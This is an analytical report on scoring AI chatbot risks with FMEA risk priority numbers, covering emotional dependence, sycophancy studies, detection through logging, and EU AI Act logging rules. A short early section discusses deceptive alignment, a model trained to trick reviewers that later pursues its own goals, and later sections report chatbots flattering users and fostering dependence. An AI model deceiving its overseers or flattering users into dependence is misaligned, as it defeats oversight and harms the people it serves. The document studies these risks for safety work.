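Boston and colleagues identified the defect by looking at the pattern of findings across runs, and they think it should be fixed first. But the sorting rules alone would have left it to automated tracking. A defect that affects every run would presumably have rated high on both probability and exposure, so including those two factors in the experiment might have corrected the error. Sorting by severity avoids invalid arithmetic, but it can miss a problem whose individual effects look minor.

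### Deceptive alignment as a worksheet entry

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, also from SaferAI, has a sample entry that applies FMEA terms to deceptive alignment, a failure that nobody can yet measure in those terms. In the example, training rewards a model for output that tricks human reviewers, and the model later takes harmful actions to achieve its own goals. According to the entry, the "extreme criticality score" justifies more investment in estimating and reducing the risk.

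The entry contains no numbers, so the objection to multiplying ordinal ratings doesn't apply to it. Problems arise if a team converts the words into an RPN. With severity and detection both rated 10, even an occurrence rating of 2 gives an RPN of 200, which is less than the 216 for a failure rated 6 on all three scales. A team that ranked both by RPN would work on the moderate failure first. The entry also describes detection as "extremely low", which makes it easy to read the scale backwards. A team that entered 1 for detection instead of 10 would get an RPN of 20.

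Deceptive alignment deserves more study because it could lead to a catastrophic outcome that developers can't rule out and would struggle to notice. Reaching that conclusion doesn't require a score. Calling the result a score suggests a precision that the occurrence rating in particular lacks, since "low but non-zero" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a billion.

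## Harm that builds up over many interactions

The chatbot's safety team gave emotional dependence an occurrence rating of 5 without deciding what counts as one occurrence. A reviewer can tell when the chatbot gave dangerous dosing advice because the advice appears in a particular reply. Dependence is harder to count because it builds up over many interactions and can't be traced to a single reply.

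Cumulative harms such as dependence are easy to confuse with other kinds of harm that need different ratings:

| Kind of harm | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Many interactions add up in one person | A user becomes dependent over months |
| Diffuse | Many people each lose a little | Millions of users enjoy their friends' company slightly less |
| Rare and severe | A single interaction does grave damage to a few people | A user takes a dangerous dose |
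| Cascading | One failure sets off another | A technician follows an outdated repair procedure that a model presents as current |

A harm can be both cumulative and diffuse. If months of chatbot use left 100 million people slightly lonelier, the harm would build up slowly but stay small for each person.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes "longitudinal effects", which grow stronger or appear only as people use a system for longer. These effects can be emotional, cognitive or clinical, or they can involve people's beliefs. The paper argues that safety work on language models has so far concentrated on risks visible at a single point in time.

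*Who's in Charge?* describes one way small effects could compound. A person who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances that reflect the distortion, and makes the next decision in those circumstances.

### What a worksheet row assumes

Giving a failure a single rating on each scale makes sense if it is a separate event that the team can count, if one effect can represent all its effects, and if it happens at roughly one rate. A burst hose meets these conditions fairly well. Critics can argue that a cumulative harm meets none of them. If so, the team has no definite thing to rate, and a better formula than multiplication would not help.

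Deciding whether one effect and one rate are enough requires evidence about users, but the problem with treating dependence as a separate event is clear from the arithmetic alone.

### Messages, users or the whole population

The team could count dependence in at least three ways:

| What the team counts | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 1 | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| Users, over several months | 6 | 5 | 8 | 240 |
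| The population of users as a whole | 9 | 10 | 8 | 720 |

A single chatbot message that deepens a user's dependence does almost no harm, and a reviewer who reads it will see nothing wrong, but the chatbot sends such messages all the time. Over several months, they seriously harm some users. Across the population, some people will almost certainly become dependent, and the total harm is grave.

Each set of ratings is defensible, but they lead to different decisions. A score of 90 puts dependence below agreement with false beliefs (192) and under a threshold of 100, while a score of 720 is almost four times the score for agreement with false beliefs.

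Even if every row uses the same unit, the choice of unit still affects the ranking. If the team counted occurrences across 100 million conversations a day, every failure mode on the worksheet, even the rare dangerous dose, would get an occurrence rating of 10. With the other ratings unchanged, dependence would score 480, the dangerous dose 360 and false beliefs 240, so the dose would move from last place to second.

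Unlike risk priority numbers, expected losses give the same ranking whether they are calculated per user or per message. Suppose that 2% of users become dependent on the AI over a period in which each user sends 1,000 messages, and that each case does 500 units of harm. The expected loss is 10 units per user, which is 0.01 per message or 1 billion for 100 million users. The ranking doesn't change because switching from users to messages divides the expected loss of every failure mode by 1,000. The ratings used in risk priority numbers can't be converted this way because they stop at 10 and their steps don't represent equal ratios.

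The upper limit matters most for diffuse harm. A failure mode with a severity of 1 can't have an RPN above 1 × 10 × 10 = 100, so it can't exceed a threshold of 100, however many people it affects. A company might want such a limit, but it should choose it deliberately rather than inherit it from the scale. NVIDIA's formula creates a similar problem by lowering the score of harm that builds up gradually.

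### One row or five

The team must also decide how finely to divide a failure. *Who's in Charge?* lists several signs that a user relies too much on an AI system. A team could make five of them into separate failure modes:

- seeking support from the chatbot very often
- returning to it compulsively
- dismissing help from people
- calling it the only one who understands
- becoming distressed when it is unavailable

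Each of the five parts of dependence is less common than dependence as a whole, so the team might lower the occurrence rating from 5 to 3 and leave the other ratings alone. Each part would then score 6 × 3 × 8 = 144. Dependence ranked first at 240 as a single failure mode. After the split, agreement with false beliefs would rank first at 192, with the five parts tied below it, even though the chatbot has not changed.

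The size of the drop depends on the rating table. On the carmakers' table, a failure rate one-fifth of that for a rating of 5 is rated 4, so each part would score 192 and tie with false beliefs. All five parts would still exceed a threshold of 100 with either rating, so splitting distorts priorities more when a team works down from the top of the list than when it acts on every score above the threshold.

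Adding the scores back together doesn't undo the split, because five times 144 is 720, three times the original score. Expected losses add up correctly, provided the team doesn't count the same harm in two rows. Double counting would be hard to avoid here, since one user can show all five signs.

Engineers can also split a mechanical failure into several rows, for example one for each cause of a leaking seal. But different teams can all start from the machine's parts list, and no such list exists for the ways a person can become dependent on a chatbot.

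### What single conversations reveal

*Who's in Charge?* uses the largest sample of real conversations, 1.5 million between consumers and Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated three kinds of "disempowerment potential" in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe: the user could form false beliefs, adopt the chatbot's moral judgments in place of their own, or let it make personal decisions for them.

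Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of an acute crisis. Severe attachment to the chatbot and severe reliance on it each appeared in more than one in 10,000.

These ratings describe what could happen. The researchers also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for moral judgments in none. They think these figures are probably too low, because a user who regrets following advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

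The AI ratings are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale, a one-level difference can mean rating a moderate case as severe.

The researchers examined each conversation in isolation, which is a bigger limitation for cumulative harm. Some of their levels describe habits, such as a user who "outsources many decisions and actions across domains". A long conversation can contain evidence of a habit, but a user who asks for one decision a day in separate conversations might look unremarkable in each of them.

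Because the researchers did not link each user's conversations, the rates per conversation also can't be converted to rates per user. The average risk of a severe case, 0.076% per conversation, is close to the rate for an occurrence rating of 5 on the carmakers' table. If someone had one conversation a day for a year, and each carried that risk independently of the others, the chance of at least one severe case would be about 24%, which would get a rating of 10. The true figure for a typical user is probably much lower, because severe cases are likely to cluster in the same people.

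### Trials that last for weeks

Some of the best-known evidence on dependence comes from single encounters, although experiments can follow the same people over time. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some used a sycophantic version that endorsed their actions. Compared with the others, these participants rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

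The journal version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, adds an experiment with 801 people who read a reply to an imagined conflict. Sycophantic replies again made participants feel more in the right and less willing to make amends, whether they thought the reply came from a person or an AI system. The paper uses "dependence" to mean trusting the chatbot and being willing to return to it after one exchange. This gives a reason to expect repeated use but doesn't show how repeated use affects people.

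*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial that found smaller effects. The trial assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. Satisfaction with real-life social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with other people, how well they felt other people understood them, or their emotional well-being.

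The sycophantic group was also more inclined than the neutral group to ask the chatbot, rather than friends and family, for advice. This shift appeared early and persisted, so it isn't evidence of an effect that grows with each conversation. Participants did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks.

Users can become more attached to a chatbot without measurable harm to their health. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship with the user, for example by showing emotion and sharing personal details, while others avoided one. Compared with participants who used relationship-avoiding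 versions, those who used relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, but their emotional and social health was no better or worse.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, also found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. They assigned 183 people to either talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Only 155 finished, and a trial with fewer than 80 people in each group is likely to miss any difference much smaller than 0.45 standard deviations. The effect on social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found was only 0.20. The null result therefore rules out a large average harm over three weeks, but the trial could have missed a small one.

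In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels.

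But participants chose how long to talk, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. It did randomize conversation topics. After adjustment for time spent, people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users twice and found that more intense use of AI companions was associated with lower well-being later. The paper's subtitle attributes this to less contact with people, but the estimated indirect effect through in-person time with others was only −0.02, compared with a direct effect of −0.11.

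The best evidence that ordinary AI use affects people comes from an experiment in which people stopped using it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group was still less lonely two weeks after the trial ended. It also had more in-person contact with people. Emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

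Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants reported that, without AI, they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. If that explains the result, the harm came from good answers to ordinary questions, and reviewers looking for signs of emotional dependence would have missed it.

The result still needs replication. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. Before the final survey, 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues also recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most dependent users.

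### Whether one effect and one rate are enough

An average effect of 0.10 standard deviations could mean that everyone became slightly lonelier, or that one user in ten became lonelier by a full standard deviation and the rest did not change. A team might give the slight harm a severity of 2 and the larger harm a severity of 6. Both would get an occurrence rating of 10 on the carmakers' table. With a detection rating of 8, the RPNs would be 160 and 480, even though the average harm is the same.

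The trials disagree about which picture is closer to the truth. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. Kirk and colleagues found that people responded in different ways. They sorted participants by whether they came to like the chatbot more or less, and whether they felt more or less sad when conversations ended:

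| Change over four weeks | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked it more, felt sadder at parting | 45.2% |
| Liked it less, felt sadder at parting | 23.0% |
| Liked it less, felt less sad at parting | 18.1% |
| Liked it more, felt no sadder at parting | 13.8% |

When users like a chatbot less but grow sadder at parting from it, Kirk and colleagues regard this as a sign that dependence is forming. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, an increase of about four percentage points. The pattern isn't a diagnosis, and these participants may not have come to any harm.

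Occurrence also varies. In *Who's in Charge?*, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. A single rate for the whole product would describe neither group. Using one rate also simplifies mechanical failures, since a truck that carries heavy loads over bad roads wears out sooner than one that does not.

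### The comparison with wear, fatigue and corrosion

Engineers have long used FMEA for failures that develop gradually, such as tire wear, pipe corrosion, and fatigue cracks in metal axles. An axle breaks from the combined effect of many turns of the wheel, just as a user becomes dependent over many messages. Engineers define the axle's failure as a fracture and rate occurrence by the share of axles that fracture within their design life.

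This is a good reply, and the chatbot's team could use the same method. The team could define the failure as a user scoring above a set threshold on a dependence questionnaire within a year, and rate occurrence by the share of users who do. This would settle what to count, and the team would be less tempted to split the failure because all five signs could contribute to one score. Gradual onset alone is therefore no reason to think that the RPN works less well for AI.

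But unlike the chatbot's team, the engineers can measure the damage before the failure happens, by checking the length of a crack, the depth of a tire's tread or the thickness of a pipe's wall, and they know that a longer crack means a weaker axle.

Researchers can measure dependence too. Fang and colleagues used a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, and participants averaged 1.45 after the first week. Operators, however, usually have conversations rather than questionnaire answers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that models that estimate a person's psychological state from text give only weak approximations without proper validation. It is also unclear how far a high score indicates harm. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment rose without a measurable loss of health, and the coders who agreed well on signs of overreliance found harm in far fewer transcripts.

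Engineers also know roughly how damage depends on use. They load test pieces until they break and record how many cycles each load takes. A common approximation, Miner's rule, then adds up the fractions of life used. If an axle would last 100,000 cycles under a heavy load and 1,000,000 under a light one, 50,000 heavy cycles and 300,000 light ones use up

50,000 / 100,000 + 300,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8

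of its life. The rule can be inaccurate, partly because the order of the loads can matter, but it gives the engineers an estimate for combinations they have never tested.

Nobody has a comparable rule for chatbots, or even an agreed measure of the dose. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more in people with older accounts, but that minutes of daily use made no difference. The trial by Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly the model sought a relationship, and attachment peaked at a moderate level because the most intense version put people off. Unlike a cracked axle, people can also recover without intervention, as the drop in loneliness after two weeks without AI suggests. Adding up a user's past conversations could therefore give a misleading estimate of the damage.

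The chatbot's users are also a less stable population than a batch of axles, partly because the chatbot changes between releases. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model was more than halfway to the level that produced the most attachment.

Users also choose how much they use a chatbot, and the harm may affect that choice. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who felt sadder at parting from the AI were more likely to want AI companionship in future. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Machines can have similar feedback. For example, a worn bearing vibrates more and so wears faster, but engineers can measure that on a test rig.

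Engineers can also run a bearing until it fails, but researchers can't ethically expose people to a chatbot until they come to harm. These trials lasted at most four weeks, whereas the dependence listed on the worksheet builds up over months. Zhao and colleagues point out that trials that introduce people to AI will also become harder to run, because more and more people already use it.

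## Detection ratings and what is logged after deployment

The chatbot's safety team gave emotional dependence a detection rating of 8 because a reviewer could read any one of the conversations involved and find nothing wrong. The team assumed that the company had kept the conversation and that a reviewer would open it. It also assumed that detection is the reviewer's job, although testers or users might detect the problem instead.

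### Before release, during use or afterwards

Testers can catch a behavior before the company releases the chatbot, users can notice it during a conversation, and the company can find it later in its records. A detection rating could describe any of these, and industries differ in which they use.

In manufacturing, the detection rating usually covers only the time before a product leaves the factory. The car industry manual that Wheeler used rates the chance of catching a problem at the design stage, and teams analyzing a production process normally rate the chance of catching a defect before the part leaves the plant. A problem that the driver is the first to notice counts as a detection failure.

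Hospitals can't draw the line there, because the patient is present while the process runs. In *Enhancing patient care quality and safety under the hospital-wide "One Bed" model*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese hospital that may put patients in a free bed outside the department that treats their illness. Their detection rating covers the likelihood of detecting a failure "after it has occurred", and a 10 means staff are very unlikely to detect it in time.

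The radiation therapy tables that Mercolli and colleagues use give the probability that a failure goes undetected, but no deadline for detecting it. Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) use the same tables in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* and warn that scoring can become inconsistent, even within one team, because it is unclear when an error counts as "detected in time".

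The choice of meaning can change the chatbot's ranking. The last column below repeats the original worksheet, and the other two use invented ratings:

| Failure mode | Testers before release | User during use | Company afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice on a medicine dose | D = 3, RPN 54 | D = 7, RPN 126 | D = 4, RPN 72 |
| Agreeing with a user's false belief | D = 4, RPN 128 | D = 9, RPN 288 | D = 6, RPN 192 |
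| Emotional dependence built up over months | D = 10, RPN 300 | D = 8, RPN 240 | D = 8, RPN 240 |

Testers can state false beliefs to the chatbot and see whether it agrees, but they can't reproduce months of use before a release. Users have trouble noticing when the chatbot agrees with a false belief, because they hold the belief themselves. Agreement with false beliefs therefore ranks first if detection means that the user notices the failure, and second otherwise.

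Testing before release also makes detection and occurrence harder to separate. If testers catch a behavior and the company removes it, users encounter it less often, so the team could lower either rating, but lowering both counts the same test twice. For false beliefs, lowering detection from 6 to 3 gives an RPN of 96, and also lowering occurrence from 8 to 4 reduces it to 48.

Detection ratings can be confusing when the failure mode is itself a failure of detection. In one row, Li and colleagues rate how likely anyone is to detect that nurses aren't accurately monitoring a patient's vital signs.

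### Whether users notice

A company can keep few records and rely on complaints only if users notice most failures and report them. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. The model found some kind of failure in 62,557 of them. Users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these. In 12% they reacted, for instance by correcting the chatbot, and in the remaining 9% they reacted to some problems and missed others.

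The 79% overstates how much users miss. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so they had no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible.

Potts and Sudhof's own figures imply that single-message conversations account for most of the invisible failures, although they deny it. If every failure in a single-message conversation counted as invisible, it would take about 36,000 of them to raise the invisible share of failures from 50% in longer conversations to 79% overall. Those 36,000 would be 73% of all invisible failures. If some single-message failures were visible, the number would have to be higher.

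Users may also notice a failure and say nothing. The most common pattern in the data is what Potts and Sudhof call "the walkaway", in which the user stops replying even though the chatbot hasn't met their need. Some of these users presumably detected the failure and protected themselves by looking elsewhere, but the company has only a record of a conversation that ended, as successful ones also do.

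In another common pattern, "the confidence trap", the chatbot states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users often know the subject and can check the answer. A single detection rating for "wrong answers" would therefore be too high for programmers and too low for users who can't check the answers they get.

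#### The test with newer models

Potts and Sudhof tested whether the pattern was out of date by having four newer models answer the messages from 2,000 single-message conversations in the older data. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible.

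The fall in the failure rate is useful evidence about occurrence. But the test can't show whether people notice the failures of newer models. No user saw the new replies, so nobody could object to them, and nearly every failure was bound to count as invisible.

#### How far to trust the labels

The labels also have weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of labels for the type of failure, with a kappa of 0.84. They reached that level when both saw only the same report of tags, such as "factual error" or "user corrects AI", which three models had assigned to each conversation. When they read the conversations directly, the kappa fell to 0.62.

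Agreement on the underlying tags was lower, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors and 0.46 for false confidence. So part of the final agreement comes from giving both models the same uncertain evidence. None of these figures compare the models with people. Among the named patterns of failure, the models agreed least about "the drift", in which a conversation loses touch with what the user wanted, often gradually (kappa 0.32).

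Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that the labeling may have worked partly because the annotators were far more capable than the models they were judging. A company monitoring its best model has no stronger model to do the labeling. In the test with newer models, three of the four models tested also helped label the results. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that models judge their own replies leniently.

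#### An experiment on sycophancy

Controlled experiments avoid the labeling problem because the researchers know which replies are bad. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 novices tried to fix two faulty machine learning programs, using a different chatbot for each program. One chatbot was sycophantic and endorsed the participants' mistaken ideas, while the other corrected them. Participants did significantly worse with the sycophantic chatbot and spent more of their time following unhelpful advice.

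In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 24 participants (71%) did not mention anything like sycophancy. Twelve of the 17 had noticed no difference between the chatbots, and the other five mentioned things such as formatting or tone. On average, participants rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable.

The sample was small, the sessions were short, and the participants were all students working on one technical task. They reported more alternative ideas and more progress with the corrective chatbot, so they did notice some difference. But they could compare versions of the chatbot, which ordinary users can't do because they talk to only one.

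Some participants blamed themselves. One thought they got a worse result from the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions, and a user who thinks that has no reason to complain to the company. Yet half of the participants described real chatbots changing their answers to keep agreeing with them, so people can know that chatbots do this and still not notice when it happens to them.

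### From a conversation to a reviewer

If users seldom report a failure, detection falls to the company. To find a case of emotional dependence, the company must have logged the conversations, be able to link one user's sessions, flag the pattern and have someone review the flag. The share of cases it finds is

share logged × share linkable × share flagged × share reviewed

These are proportions, so the company can legitimately multiply them, provided it measures each one among the cases that got past the previous step. A failure that is complete in one message, such as dangerous dosing advice, needs no linking. With invented figures:

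| | Logged | Linkable | Flagged | Reviewed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence, current logging | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| Dependence, better logging | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.315 |
| One-message failure, current logging | 0.6 | Not needed | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| One-message failure, better logging | 1.0 | Not needed | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Better logging finds five times as many cases of dependence but only two-thirds more one-message failures. Most of the gain for dependence comes from linking users' sessions. Raising only the linkable share, to 0.9, would bring the share of dependence cases found to 0.189. Logging every conversation without better linking would bring it to 0.105, and a perfect flagging model alone would bring it to 0.09. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations did not link users' sessions, so its linkable share would be zero.

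The steps also affect one another. Suppose that 20,000 of a million users are dependent, ignoring logging and linking. A flagging model that catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else produces 14,000 correct flags and 49,000 false ones. The company can review half of these, or 31,500. It then switches to a more sensitive model that catches 90% of the dependent users but wrongly flags 15% of the others. This produces 165,000 flags, and the company can still review only 31,500, or about 19%. It now finds about 17% of the dependent users instead of 35%, even though the new model flags more of them.

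The average flagged share may not apply to the people who matter most. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours a day is probably logged in, so their sessions are easy to link. But a user who is embarrassed about the habit might delete conversations or use a second account. The company can also flag only what appears in the text. If good answers to ordinary questions make people lonelier, as the trial by Zhao and colleagues suggests, the flagged share for that harm would be close to zero whatever the company logs.

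### What better logging does to the score

On the radiation therapy table, better logging would not change the RPN. That table gives a 10 to any failure that goes undetected more than 20% of the time. The company misses 93.7% of dependence cases with its current logging and would miss 68.5% with better logging, so the rating is 10 either way. For a rating of 9, it would have to find at least 80% of cases, and the four shares would need to average about 0.95.

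The company could draw up a coarser table for itself, with one point for every tenth of the cases it misses, rounded up. Keeping the original severity and occurrence ratings, and using the one-message figures for both the dose and false beliefs, the scores would be:

| Failure mode | S × O | Current logging | Better logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice on a medicine dose | 18 | 18 × 8 = 144 | 18 × 7 = 126 |
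| Agreeing with a user's false belief | 32 | 32 × 8 = 256 | 32 × 7 = 224 |
| Emotional dependence built up over months | 30 | 30 × 10 = 300 | 30 × 7 = 210 |

Dependence drops below false beliefs in the ranking because linking sessions helps the company find dependence but not the other two failures. A detection rating should work this way if the company can act on what it finds.

The detection rating alone can greatly change a risk priority number. With severity at 6 and occurrence at 5, dependence scores 90 if detection is 3, which would put it under a threshold of 100. If detection is 10, it scores 300 and would lead the original worksheet by more than 100 points. To get a 3 on the radiation therapy table, the company must miss no more than about one case in 200, while the coarser table would allow it to miss 30%.

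#### When finding more cases raises the score

A company can use logs to learn how often a failure happens as well as to catch individual cases. A company with poor records might know of very few dependent users and give dependence an occurrence rating of 2 and a detection rating of 10. With a severity rating of 6, the RPN is 6 × 2 × 10 = 120. After improving its logging, the company discovers that dependence is common. It raises occurrence to 8 and lowers detection to 3, so the RPN rises to 6 × 8 × 3 = 144.

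The score has gone up although the chatbot is the same and the company is now much better at spotting people in trouble. The old score was wrong. If dependence was equally common before, the first RPN should have been 6 × 8 × 10 = 480, and it has since improved to 144. A team that re-rates a row after changing its logging should correct the old occurrence rating before comparing the two scores, because otherwise a company could lower its RPN by keeping worse records.

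In principle, a company can correct its occurrence estimate for the cases it misses. If it found 63 cases through a process that catches 6.3% of them, there were probably about 1,000. This correction requires the catch rate, which the company can't learn from its own logs. To estimate that rate, it could give a random sample of users a dependence questionnaire and check what share of the high scorers the logging process had already found.

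Factory inspectors also miss defects, and many adverse events in hospitals go unreported. But manufacturers often learn about missed defects later through warranty claims, while a user who has become dependent on a chatbot may keep using it without reporting a problem.

### Finding a failure too late

Detection after release may come too late to prevent harm. If a reviewer reads dangerous dosing advice the next morning, the user may already have taken the medicine, though the review can still help the company protect other users. The original worksheet gave this failure a detection rating of 4 because a reviewer could check the advice against a reference book. If the rating counts only detection before harm occurs, and nobody checks the reply before the user sees it, the rating becomes 10 and the RPN rises from 72 to 9 × 2 × 10 = 180, above the threshold of 100.

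A cumulative harm is harder to find than a one-message failure, but it leaves more time to act once it is found. A company that links sessions might notice growing dependence after three weeks and still have months to respond, whereas an automated filter on dosing advice has perhaps a second. The original ratings of 8 and 4 reflect only how hard each failure is to find.

Whether a failure is detected "in time" also depends on what the company can do about it. The company can block or correct a reply, but it is less clear what it should do about a user who has become dependent, and cutting that person off might also cause harm. If the company has no response, finding the case hardly reduces the risk, so a lower detection rating is misleading.

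### Checks on proton therapy

Defenders of the RPN can reply that detection ratings have always depended on the controls around a product. A failing pump is easier to catch if it has a pressure gauge. The report by Emert and colleagues is a good example of this, partly because one of the controls it studies is also a log.

Proton therapy treats tumors with a beam that a machine steers from spot to spot. Before treatment, physicists can check a patient's plan by firing the planned beam into a detector and measuring the dose, by firing the beam and calculating the dose from the machine's log files, or by recalculating the dose with a second program, without using the beam. Five treatment centers rated 44 failure modes assuming no such check, then rated them again assuming each method was used.

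| Checking method | Change in the total of the RPNs |
|---|---|
| Machine log files | −40.3% |
| Measurement with a detector | −34.7% |
| Independent recalculation | −8.5% |

The failure modes stayed the same throughout, so the differences come entirely from the controls. An AI company could do the same by rating its failures with no monitoring, then with reviews of single conversations, then with linked sessions. Those ratings would show what each logging regime is supposed to achieve, so they would be more informative than a single detection rating that doesn't state the regime.

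The percentages deserve less trust because they are experts' expectations, not counts of errors caught. Emert and colleagues accept that the ratings are ordinal and describe the occurrence and detection scales as highly nonlinear, but they still multiply the ratings for consistency and convenience. They present the results as a comparison of methods under one scoring system, not as measurements of risk.

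The figure for log files also leaves out failures of the logs themselves. Emert and colleagues listed two, in which the machine fails to write its log or saves wrong data to it, but dropped both because fewer than half of the experts had enough experience to score them. They dropped two failure modes involving the recalculation for the same reason, so the omission does not favor log files alone. A company that assumes its logs are complete when it rates its chatbot's detection would also be leaving out log failures. Emert and colleagues advise centers not to replace measurements with log files unless they also validate the logs.

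The reply is right that the dependence on controls is not new. But the proton machine's logs are much better suited to detecting failures than a chatbot's. Physicists can calculate the dose from the machine's record of the beam's delivery, while nobody can calculate a chatbot's effect on a user from the words in its logs. Of the three methods, only log files let physicists reconstruct the dose for each day and add it up over the course of treatment. This is equivalent to linking a user's sessions, and a hospital can do it because it knows which patient is being treated.

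Proton therapy centers choose their own checks, but an AI company's logging depends partly on its customers and on privacy law. The same chatbot may therefore need different detection ratings for different groups of users.

### Retention, contracts and privacy

Many companies delete conversations after a set period. If dependence takes three months to show and the company keeps conversations for 30 days, reviewers can never see the whole pattern, however well they link the remaining sessions. They can still catch a one-message failure if they review the message before it is deleted. One compromise is to delete the text but keep a running score for each user, but the score is still sensitive personal information, and reviewers can't check it after the conversations are deleted.

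Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the AI company agrees not to store prompts and replies after the model has answered. Automated filters can still check each message in transit, so the company may catch dangerous dosing advice, but it can't review the conversation afterwards or compare it with last month's. If 40% of use falls under such contracts, the share logged can't exceed 0.6, and the company can't achieve the "better logging" in the example. The customer may keep its own logs, but then detection depends on whether the customer reviews them.

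In privacy-preserving analysis, an AI model summarizes or classifies conversations, and staff see only totals for large groups, such as the share of conversations about loneliness. This can make the company's occurrence rating more accurate without exposing anyone's messages. It does much less for detection, because staff can't help a user they can't identify, so the analysis alone doesn't justify a lower detection rating.

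Logging creates its own risk because records of intimate conversations can leak or end up in court. Emert and colleagues scored the data-handling part of each check separately because extra steps can make some failures more likely. A chatbot's safety team could likewise add a row for the exposure of stored conversations, and that row's RPN would rise as the company kept more of them.

### The EU's logging and monitoring rules

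The EU's AI Act imposes logging duties only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A 2026 amendment left these three articles unchanged, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but postponed when they apply.

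Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, explains that the delay covers the main obligations for high-risk systems, which include logging. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, the dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications |
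| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after release and report serious incidents. The EU's amending regulation requires a monitoring plan and gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for it. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists the monitoring and reporting duties as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. Their practical effect before August 2028 is unclear, because the rules that class those products' AI as high-risk have been postponed.

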